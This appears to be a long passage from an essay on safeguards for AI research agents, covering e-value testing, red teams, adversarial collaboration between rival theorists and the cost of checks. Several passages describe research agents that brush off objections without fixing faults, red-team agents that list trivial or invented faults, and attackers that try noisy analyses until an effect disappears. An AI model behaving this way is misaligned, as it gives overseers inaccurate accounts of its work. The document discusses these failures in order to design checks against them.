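
e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and declares the hypothesis supported if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted risk of a false positive. For a risk of 10%, the product has to reach 10.

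The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each e-value averages 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever turning $1 into $10. The agent can therefore choose each test based on earlier results, and stop at any point, without raising the risk of a false positive above 10%.

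The table shows the published example for ZAP70, whose numbers fit κ = 0.5.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity correlate with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter the gene's activity also alter the pathway's? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
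| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues give no e-value for the failed test, but their final product implies that it counted as a p-value of 1.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that agents can violate. The agent must choose each test without seeing the data that the test will use, so POPPER shows the designing agent only column names and descriptions. And whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test must also be true. To check the system, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no hypothesis could be right. On three benchmarks, POPPER wrongly supported between 8.2% and 10.3% of hypotheses, close to or below the 10% limit. Without the relevance check, the range was 13.4% to 34.0%. With the same formula but a weaker language model, the rate on one benchmark rose to 78%.

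Shuffling also removes misleading patterns that real data contain. Genes active in the same immune cells will correlate across tissues whether or not one regulates the other. The second test in the table could therefore easily succeed for a false hypothesis, and running it on shuffled data could not reveal this weakness.

POPPER's tests try to refute the null hypothesis, so it is not quite a red team either. Each success supports the original claim, and a failure only leaves it unproven. But an attacker could use the same arithmetic to try to refute the author's claim, requiring a product of at least 20 to reject it. A true claim would then have at most a 5% chance of being rejected, however many attacks it faced, as long as each p-value was valid.

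### An attack that ends in an experiment

Suppose that in the invented classifier experiment, the author agent has fixed the warm-up bug but never checked the baseline. It is about to report that the new training schedule raises accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, above the plan's threshold of 0.5. A red team could work as follows:

1. A separate program starts a fresh agent, preferably on a different language model, and gives it the claim, the plan, the development data and the code. It withholds the author's reasoning, since an explanation of why the baseline is fair might persuade the attacker not to check it.
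2. Before running anything, the attacker names the most likely way in which the claim is false. Here it suspects that the images for the two schedules went through different processing.
3. It registers an experiment and the result that would defeat the claim. The program will score all the trained models again on images resized by the same code, and the claim fails if the gain drops below 0.5 points.
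4. The program runs the experiment on the sealed test images and logs the query. The gain drops to 0.40.
5. The author has to correct the analysis and rerun it, or run an experiment showing that the attack was mistaken. Until then, the program does not release the report.

The program should order the same attack when a result does not support the hypothesis. Otherwise, errors that hide a real improvement would get less scrutiny than errors that create a false one.

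The last step is needed because an author can answer an objection in words without changing anything. Research agents often do this even with faults they found themselves. But a correction can introduce new errors, as Wessel's trainees showed, so the program should also repeat its earlier tests after each correction.

Red teams also report trivial faults to justify their pay. Tiago Lubiana, one of the five people who examined Coles's study, thought the code was better than most he had seen. "But I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something," he writes in Lubiana (2020), *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*. Most of his comments were about code style, though the arbiter judged one of his 11 reports to be major. The challenge paid as much for ten $10 faults as for one major error, and an agent can list ten small faults in seconds. An agent should therefore get credit only for faults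 whose correction changes the conclusion.

Requiring the attacker to run an experiment also exposes many invented faults, because correcting a nonexistent bug does not change the result. However, an attacker can still try noisy analyses until the effect disappears, as agent B's instructions encouraged. An attack should therefore count only if its analysis is precise enough to have detected the claimed effect. The program should also log every attempt by the attacker, for the same reason that it logs the author's attempts.

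### Hits and false alarms

A red team that objects to everything will catch every error, so its operator also needs to know how often it objects to sound work. The operator can take finished analyses that people have checked thoroughly, plant a serious fault in half of them, and mix them all with real tasks. The hit rate is the share of planted faults that the red team identifies, and a vague warning about the right file should not count. The false-alarm rate is the share of untouched analyses in which it reports a serious fault. A person has to examine each alarm before counting it as false, since the red team may have found a real error that the earlier checks missed.

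The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common serious faults are. The table assumes that a red team with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 results.

| Results with a serious fault | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Faulty results among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
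| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18.2% |

If an author agent is already careful, most of the red team's objections will be false alarms, and an author that accepts them all will damage good results more often than it repairs bad ones. If the author is careless, nearly a fifth of the results that pass the red team's review will still be wrong.

As with planted signals, a small trial gives only a rough estimate. A red team that finds 16 of 20 planted faults could have a true hit rate between 56% and 94%.

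*Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a catalogue of automated audits of biomedical papers, reports no false alarms at its strictest threshold in a test involving 200 papers. But each audit covers only a paper's main text, and the test shows only how well the audits' overall scores separate flawed papers from sound ones. An operator would still have to check whether each fault an audit lists is real.

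## Adversarial collaboration between rival theorists

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Unlike a red team, each side has its own theory at stake. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did most to make the method known. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) presented it as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Four months later, they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke and two rivals, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, had already done something similar.

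### Rules for rivals

Mellers and colleagues suggest that scientists who are tempted to write a critique should propose joint research instead, on these terms:

1. The rivals choose an arbiter, a trusted colleague who settles disputes, collects the data and keeps control of them.
2. They agree on a first study. Each side names results that would at least partly change its mind, and says how it would interpret a result that contradicts its theory. The arbiter records the answers.
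3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
4. They publish a single paper, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. If one side pulls out, the arbiter can publish with the other.
5. They work to deadlines, because delays cause conflict.

The extra experiments are there because people think of good objections once they dislike a result. Each side can raise such an objection but has to test it.

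### A dispute about bank tellers

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a well-known error. In earlier studies, participants had read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed that people judge by how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller. Hertwig suspected that when the question is how many people fit each description, some participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

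Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which people are unlikely to read in the way Hertwig had suggested. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. The table shows the students' average estimates.

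| Experiment | Bank tellers | Combined, with "and" | Combined, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design, one other category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's follow-up, no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's follow-up, five other categories to judge | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the joint experiment, although a similar story about a man called James produced no error. Each man's follow-up then favoured his own side. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected" by the two experiments with other categories. Hertwig replied that the five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 and barely changed the estimate for the combined phrase. The choice of categories could therefore create or remove the error. The two follow-ups also used students from different universities, which may explain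 part of the difference.

Kahneman and Hertwig never agreed on a theory, but both accepted that people answer differently when they compare several categories. None of the three researchers had expected the effect of the phrase "and are" to vary between experiments. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT, they found the conjunction error for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

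### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Its members began planning in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts that Kahneman advised them.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the relevant network lies mostly at the back of the brain.

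*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded blood flow in the brains of 120 of them and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

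Leading supporters of each theory had approved the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For the two scanning methods, they tuned their analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the image? | The back of the brain; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too | Both carried the type of image; only the back reliably carried its orientation |
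| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex is active briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation faded; the prefrontal cortex responded only when the image appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

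Ferrante and colleagues consider the workspace theory's most serious failure to be the missing response when the image disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern in visual areas, so a lack of sensitivity is unlikely to explain its absence. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. The theory passed the test of lasting activity, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed such activity.

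### How an agreed test became a disputed one

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, thought the results backed its main claim. They suggested that the synchrony test failed because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the team had relaxed a rule in the plan about which electrodes to include. The team had relaxed it because there were so few electrodes, and reported similar results under a stricter rule.

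Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, emphasised the prefrontal response when each image appeared. He suggested that participants might have turned their thoughts elsewhere before the image disappeared, and so never became conscious of its disappearance. A separate reply defending the theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, because these concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing and every image was clearly visible.

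These objections are reasonable, and Dehaene proposed an experiment to test his. But his side had predicted that this design would produce a response at the end of the image, and they knew then that every image would be visible. Because the prediction is on record, readers can see that the explanation came afterwards. Without that record, readers might have taken the response at the start of the image for a complete success.

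The rivals could still disagree because each prediction depended on several assumptions. A prediction can fail even if the theory is right, for example if people do not stay aware of an image for as long as it is visible, or if too few electrodes are in the right place. The study tested claims about where consciousness arises in the brain, not the mathematical or computational core of either theory, so supporters can change the location and keep the core. Passing a test also proved little, because other theories made some of the same predictions.

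The plan also lacked a formula for combining the results into a verdict, and Ferrante and colleagues left readers to weigh the evidence. After the planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the team added another that was less sensitive to noise. The added measure showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, as the workspace theory predicts. The later reply counts synchronisation among the theory's confirmed predictions, although the planned measure had not confirmed it.

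*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), a review of the field, locates the main lesson in the measurements rather than the vagueness of the theories. A better plan could have set a minimum number of electrodes for each test and checked how long participants stayed aware of each image. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the theories again in monkeys and mice. They have fixed in advance how strongly the data must favour one hypothesis over another before they draw a conclusion.

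Both collaborations show that rivals are good at finding weaknesses in each other's evidence but often find them too late. Hertwig noticed the effect of the extra categories after Kahneman's experiment, and once the results were in, Dehaene questioned how long participants had stayed aware. People who write down their predictions can still explain a failure away, but they and everyone else can see that they are doing so.

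### Agents that argue for rival theories

Two AI systems from 2026 use parts of this procedure. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), each agent defends one theory of how people categorize things. The agents propose experiments, and the system uses a formula to pick the one likely to be most informative. It records the agents' predictions before it generates the data.

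All the data were simulated, so the correct theory was known. Without noise, the system always identified it. When more than 10% of the simulated responses were random, the system could no longer identify RULEX, a theory in which people learn a rule and its exceptions, but it correctly identified another theory at every noise level. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that their software is better at writing programs for some theories than for others, which would make the comparison unfair even with a neutral scoring rule.

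*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that studies how people use expert ratings to choose between two products. An agent designs an experiment for which two theories predict different choices, and an agent also proposes a measure for scoring the theories. The system then recruits human participants online, and another agent revises or replaces the weaker theory.

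In one run, the two final theories had the same average error. Jagadish and colleagues picked a winner after looking at plots of the results, a kind of choice that scoring rules set in advance are meant to prevent. They then remedied this well by preregistering three predictions of the winning theory and testing them on new participants. Two predictions clearly held. The third was that a difference between ratings matters more when the ratings are low. That effect was 2.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to 6.1) and was significant only in a one-sided test.

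Other systems follow less of the full procedure. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents fixed their predictions and acceptance criteria before analysing measurements. They reviewed one another's work but did not defend rival explanations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a system for particle physics, describes a planned contest in which agents that predict accurately get more computing time and agents that fail repeatedly are removed.

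No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had rival agents negotiate a test and agree in advance on what each outcome would mean. AutoCog and the system by Chandramouli and colleagues come closest, but neither requires these steps, and both study human behaviour rather than the results of training an AI model.

### A contest over a training result

Suppose a research agent reports that a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) makes an image classifier 1.2 percentage points more accurate. The agent tried 60 settings for the new optimiser but only ten for the old one. A method agent argues that the new optimiser caused the gain, and a tuning agent attributes it to the extra tuning.

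The method agent first suggests comparing both optimisers at their default settings. The tuning agent objects that the new optimiser's defaults came from earlier tuning. They agree to give the old optimiser 50 more trials, over a range of settings that both approve, and then retrain with both optimisers on new seeds. The method agent predicts that a gain of 1.0 points will remain, and the tuning agent predicts 0.1. Both give a standard deviation of 0.2, which has to cover the random variation between training runs.

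A separate program runs the experiment and scores each prediction by its probability density at the measured gain x,

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where μ is the predicted gain and σ the standard deviation. An agent that is too confident loses heavily if it is wrong, and one that is too vague scores poorly even if it is right. The program also enters a neutral forecast, in which every gain from 0 to 1.2 points is equally likely. The highest score wins.

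| Measured gain | Method agent | Tuning agent | Neutral forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.99 | 0.83 | Extra tuning |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.83 | Neither |
| 1.0 | 1.99 | 0.0001 | 0.83 | New method |

With these predictions, the tuning agent wins if the gain is below about 0.36 points, and the method agent wins if it is above about 0.74.

Suppose the program measures a gain of 0.4 points. The tuning agent's score is 29 times its rival's, so it would have won easily without the neutral forecast. But the best estimate, which neither agent had argued for, is that extra tuning explains about 0.8 of the original 1.2 points and the new optimiser explains the other 0.4.

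The method agent may now object that the range of settings suited the old optimiser better. Under Mellers and colleagues' rules, it and the tuning agent can each propose one follow-up experiment with a new prediction. The program keeps the original predictions and scores on record.

### Rivals built on the same model

Human rivals usually believe what they defend. Hertwig gave up part of his own view when he accepted that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, so his concession carried weight as evidence. Two agents that run on the same language model may disagree only because they were instructed to, so a concession from either one is weak evidence. Their agreement that a test is fair is also weak evidence, because the shared model may lead both to miss the same error.

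Using two different models should help. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) reports that structured adversarial review and mixing models improved software designs the most. This evidence is indirect, because designing software differs from explaining a result. The adversarial review also showed a clear benefit only after its prompt was redesigned.

With two models, the operator can also run the contest again with the sides swapped, before either model sees a result. If the tuning explanation wins whichever model defends it, the evidence probably favours that explanation. If the same model wins on both sides, it may be better at forecasting. Nobody seems to have compared rival agents with a single agent told to list several explanations and predict a result for each.

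## What each safeguard costs when agents do the work

A contest between rival agents needs a second model, a new experiment and a scoring program. Other safeguards need much less, and agents have lowered the price of some far more than others. In the immigration experiment, a single run by Miao and colleagues took 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents for each of its 100 statistical models. Studies with dozens of human teams take months or years, whereas Bertran and colleagues capped each AI analysis at one hour. A third of their runs failed the audit, which raises the price of a usable analysis by about half.

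A full physics analysis costs more. Moreno and colleagues used a subscription of about $200 a month, and each analysis took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset. Physicists often need years for the same work. Each analysis would cost about $3 if a team ran them back to back all month, or $200 if it ran only one. The actual cost is probably well above $3, because Moreno and colleagues could not afford the computation to repeat their comparison of language models. These figures exclude collecting the data and having a person check the result.

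People cost much more than agents. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that one project needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. Horizons' *PEER REVIEW* (2024) reports that the ERROR programme for checking psychology papers started with 250,000 Swiss francs. That is 2,500 francs for each of its 100 planned reviews, which would pay for more than a thousand of Miao and colleagues' agent runs.

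### What agents make cheap

The table gives estimates of the resources each safeguard uses when agents do most of the work. Nobody seems to have measured all eight on the same task, so most entries are judgements.

| Safeguard | Computation | Calendar time | Human attention | Fresh data | Missed discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written analysis plan | Almost none | Minutes | Little | None | Few; unplanned findings need a new test |
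| Blind analysis | Little | Hours of checking before unblinding | One decision | None | Unexpected signals in hidden data |
| Sealed test data | Little | Minutes | Little | Part of the data set | Small improvements |
| Planted signals | Little, unless models need retraining | Minutes to days | Little | None | None |
| Independent reanalysis | One analysis per checker | Hours, in parallel | Settling disagreements | None | Few |
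| Layered review | Several model runs per stage | Hours, or weeks with people | High if people approve each stage | None | Sound results held back |
| Red team | An analysis and an experiment | Hours to months | Sorting false alarms | Often | Sound results withdrawn |
| Adversarial collaboration | Two agents and an experiment | Hours to years | Approving the test | Usually | Few |

Agents save the most work where a safeguard consists of writing text or running code on existing data. For preregistration, an agent can write a detailed plan in minutes. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study, and its subtitle sums up their experience as "better science but more work". Despite the extra work, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies took no longer to be published.

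Collecting new data is still slow in most fields. A replication project in psychology took over five years for 100 studies, and faster analysis would not have sped up recruitment of participants. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Machine learning is the main exception, because another training run can produce new data.

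Human attention also remains scarce. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

### Why cheap searches need fresh data

The low prices apply to fishing for results too. If an agent tests a false hypothesis in m independent ways, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is

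1 − 0.95ᵐ

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% threshold exceeds 64% for 20 independent tests and 99% for 100. Analyses of the same data overlap, so their risk is lower. If 20 analyses are equivalent to five independent ones, the risk is about 23%. At Miao and colleagues' prices, 20 tests cost about 32 cents.

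False positives can outnumber real findings even without any fishing. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses once each, and only ten are true. With 80% power, meaning that a test detects a true effect 80% of the time, it finds eight of the ten. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also reports an average of 49.5 of the 990 false hypotheses. The share of positive results that are real is therefore

8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) = 14%

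At these rates, *The Certainty Bound* (2026) shows that most positive results are false when fewer than about 5.9% of the hypotheses are true. The share of true hypotheses could easily be lower than that for an agent that generates thousands of them.

The agent can now retest the 57.5 positive results. The table shows how much the outcome depends on which data the agent uses.

| Second test | True findings left | False findings left | Share that are real |
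|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Same analysis, same data | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Similar analysis, same data | 7.5 | 29.4 | 20% |
| Same analysis, fresh data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Repeating the analysis on the same data reproduces every chance pattern. The third row assumes a different analysis whose test statistic has a correlation of 0.9 with the first analysis's. About 59% of the false positives then pass again, compared with 5% on fresh data. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains why with a theorem from information theory. Once researchers have recorded their data, processing the record cannot add information about whether the hypothesis is true. Reanalysis can still catch mistakes such as a wrong sign, which the table's calculation leaves out.

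A second test also misses some real effects, here 1.6 of the remaining eight. An agent without fresh data could reach the same 72% reliability by lowering its significance threshold from 5% to about 0.13%, but it would then find only 3.4 of the ten true effects, about half the 6.4 it would find with fresh data.

One new test would not be enough if the agent had first tried many analyses and reported any significant result. With 20 independent analyses per hypothesis, it would find nearly all ten true effects but also report about 635 false ones. Retesting each finding once on fresh data, with a fixed analysis, would leave eight true findings and 32 false ones, so only 20% would be real.

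### When a check is worth running

A check is worth running if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the work contains an undetected error, d the chance that the check finds it, H the harm avoided by finding it, and C the cost of the check. The cost should include delays and the time people spend on false alarms. If a check costs $1.68 to run but raises a false alarm one time in ten, and a person needs an hour at $60 to dismiss it, the alarms add about $6. The check then costs nearly $8, most of it for human attention.

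Suppose an agent tries one setting for a classifier in a routine tuning run. There is a 5% chance of an error, which would waste $10 of computation, and a second agent checking the run would find half of such errors. The expected benefit of the check is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents, which is less than the check costs. But if 60 tuning runs share one scoring program, a fault in that program could waste all 60. With the same odds, checking the program once has an expected benefit of $15, about twice the cost.

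Suppose that a result will determine how a researcher spends six months of work, worth $60,000, and that the chance of an error is 20%. The same check has an expected benefit of $6,000. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of several hundred without changing whether the check is worth running.

Each check that finds no error makes the next one less valuable. If the second agent finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 20% to about 11%. Review by a person who would catch half of the remaining errors is then worth about $3,300. Review by another agent on the same model would be worth about $670, because it might miss the same errors as the first and catch only a tenth of those that remain. That is still far more than it costs, so for an important result it makes sense to run several cheap checks and then pay for an expensive one of a different kind.

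*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a similar rule without the arithmetic, directing scarce human checking towards research that is uncertain, consequential and neglected. Uncertainty raises p, and greater consequences raise H. Neglected work is also more likely to contain errors that an earlier check would have removed.

### Can automated checks swamp their readers?

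More checks produce more reports for someone to read. Suppose a team runs eight independent checks on each of 1,000 sound results, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate. About 337 results will trigger at least one false alarm. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one person 168 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

Reviewers are already in short supply. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data showing that researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the eight years covered, so the number accepted probably changed little. The trend is older than generative AI, but AI adds to the load. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers write k times as many papers and reviewers' time stays fixed, the time per paper falls to about 1/k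 of what it was. Fa and Culjak warn that agents could overwhelm scientists' capacity to verify claims.

Achim models how this could reduce the amount of verified knowledge. In the model, a journal editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good it is. Ambitious papers used to be too hard for weaker researchers to imitate. When AI makes them easy to produce, the editor has more trouble telling good work from bad, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewing becomes less rewarding, so they do less of it. Beyond a certain point, further progress in AI cannot increase the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it. If the editor can see the quality of each paper, the same progress never does harm. This is a theoretical result, and Achim does not estimate how close science is to that point.

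If the model is right, checks help readers when they reveal quality before anyone starts reading. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, a second test on fresh data cuts the positive results from 57.5 to about nine, so people have 85% less to read. A program can also handle many alarms by correcting the alleged fault, rerunning the analysis and alerting a person only if the conclusion changes. If the conclusion changed for one false alarm in ten, the 168 hours would fall to about 17.

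Skipping checks would not save attention overall. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that authors who leave AI-assisted work unchecked pass the checking on to reviewers, who know less about how the work was done. Checking has taken only part of the time that scientists save with AI. According to Achim, 46% of the scientists who reported time savings in Codreanu and colleagues' survey spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output.

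*AI-Augmented Research* (2026), another theoretical study, finds that AI summaries ease the shortage of attention but make readers' errors more alike. An AI filter that favours papers agreeing with its own answer would hide those that disagree. A team can limit this by giving people a small random sample of results to read in full, including some that every automated check has passed or rejected.

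### Which safeguards to buy first

In the ranking below, a small budget means a few dollars of computation and a few minutes of a person's time per result. A large budget means thousands of dollars, new data and several days of expert attention. With a small budget, the order depends mainly on how much money and time each safeguard takes. With a large budget, it depends on how many serious errors each safeguard is likely to remove, but the team should still run the ones that take little money and time.

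| Safeguard | Small budget | Large budget | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test data | 1 | 1, with newly collected data | Evidence: agents did much better in competitions when a separate program scored them. The base-rate calculation supports new data. |
| Written analysis plan | 2 | 4 | Mostly judgement: plans without a decision rule went with favourable verdicts, but nobody has tested whether requiring a rule prevents them. |
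| Planted signals | 3 | 5 | Judgement: they would have exposed some published errors. |
| Blind analysis | 4 | 6 | Judgement: it costs little, but its effect on agents is unmeasured. |
| Independent reanalysis | 5, by one agent on another model | 2, by people and several models | Some evidence: in 2024, teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. |
| Red team | Leave out | 3 | Weak evidence: one paid team found five major errors, with no comparison group. |
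| Layered review | Leave out | 7 | Weak evidence: six forms of review by agents did not reliably make up for the weaknesses of teams. |
| Adversarial collaboration | Leave out | 8 | Judgement: it is slow and useful mainly when two explanations compete. |

The choice for first place is the best supported. The order of the next three in the small budget matters little, because a team can usually afford them all.

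The ranking also depends on the field. An economist studying past recessions cannot collect new ones, so independent reanalysis would rank first under the large budget. In machine learning, a small model may take only minutes to train, so a new test with new seeds could also fit within the small budget.
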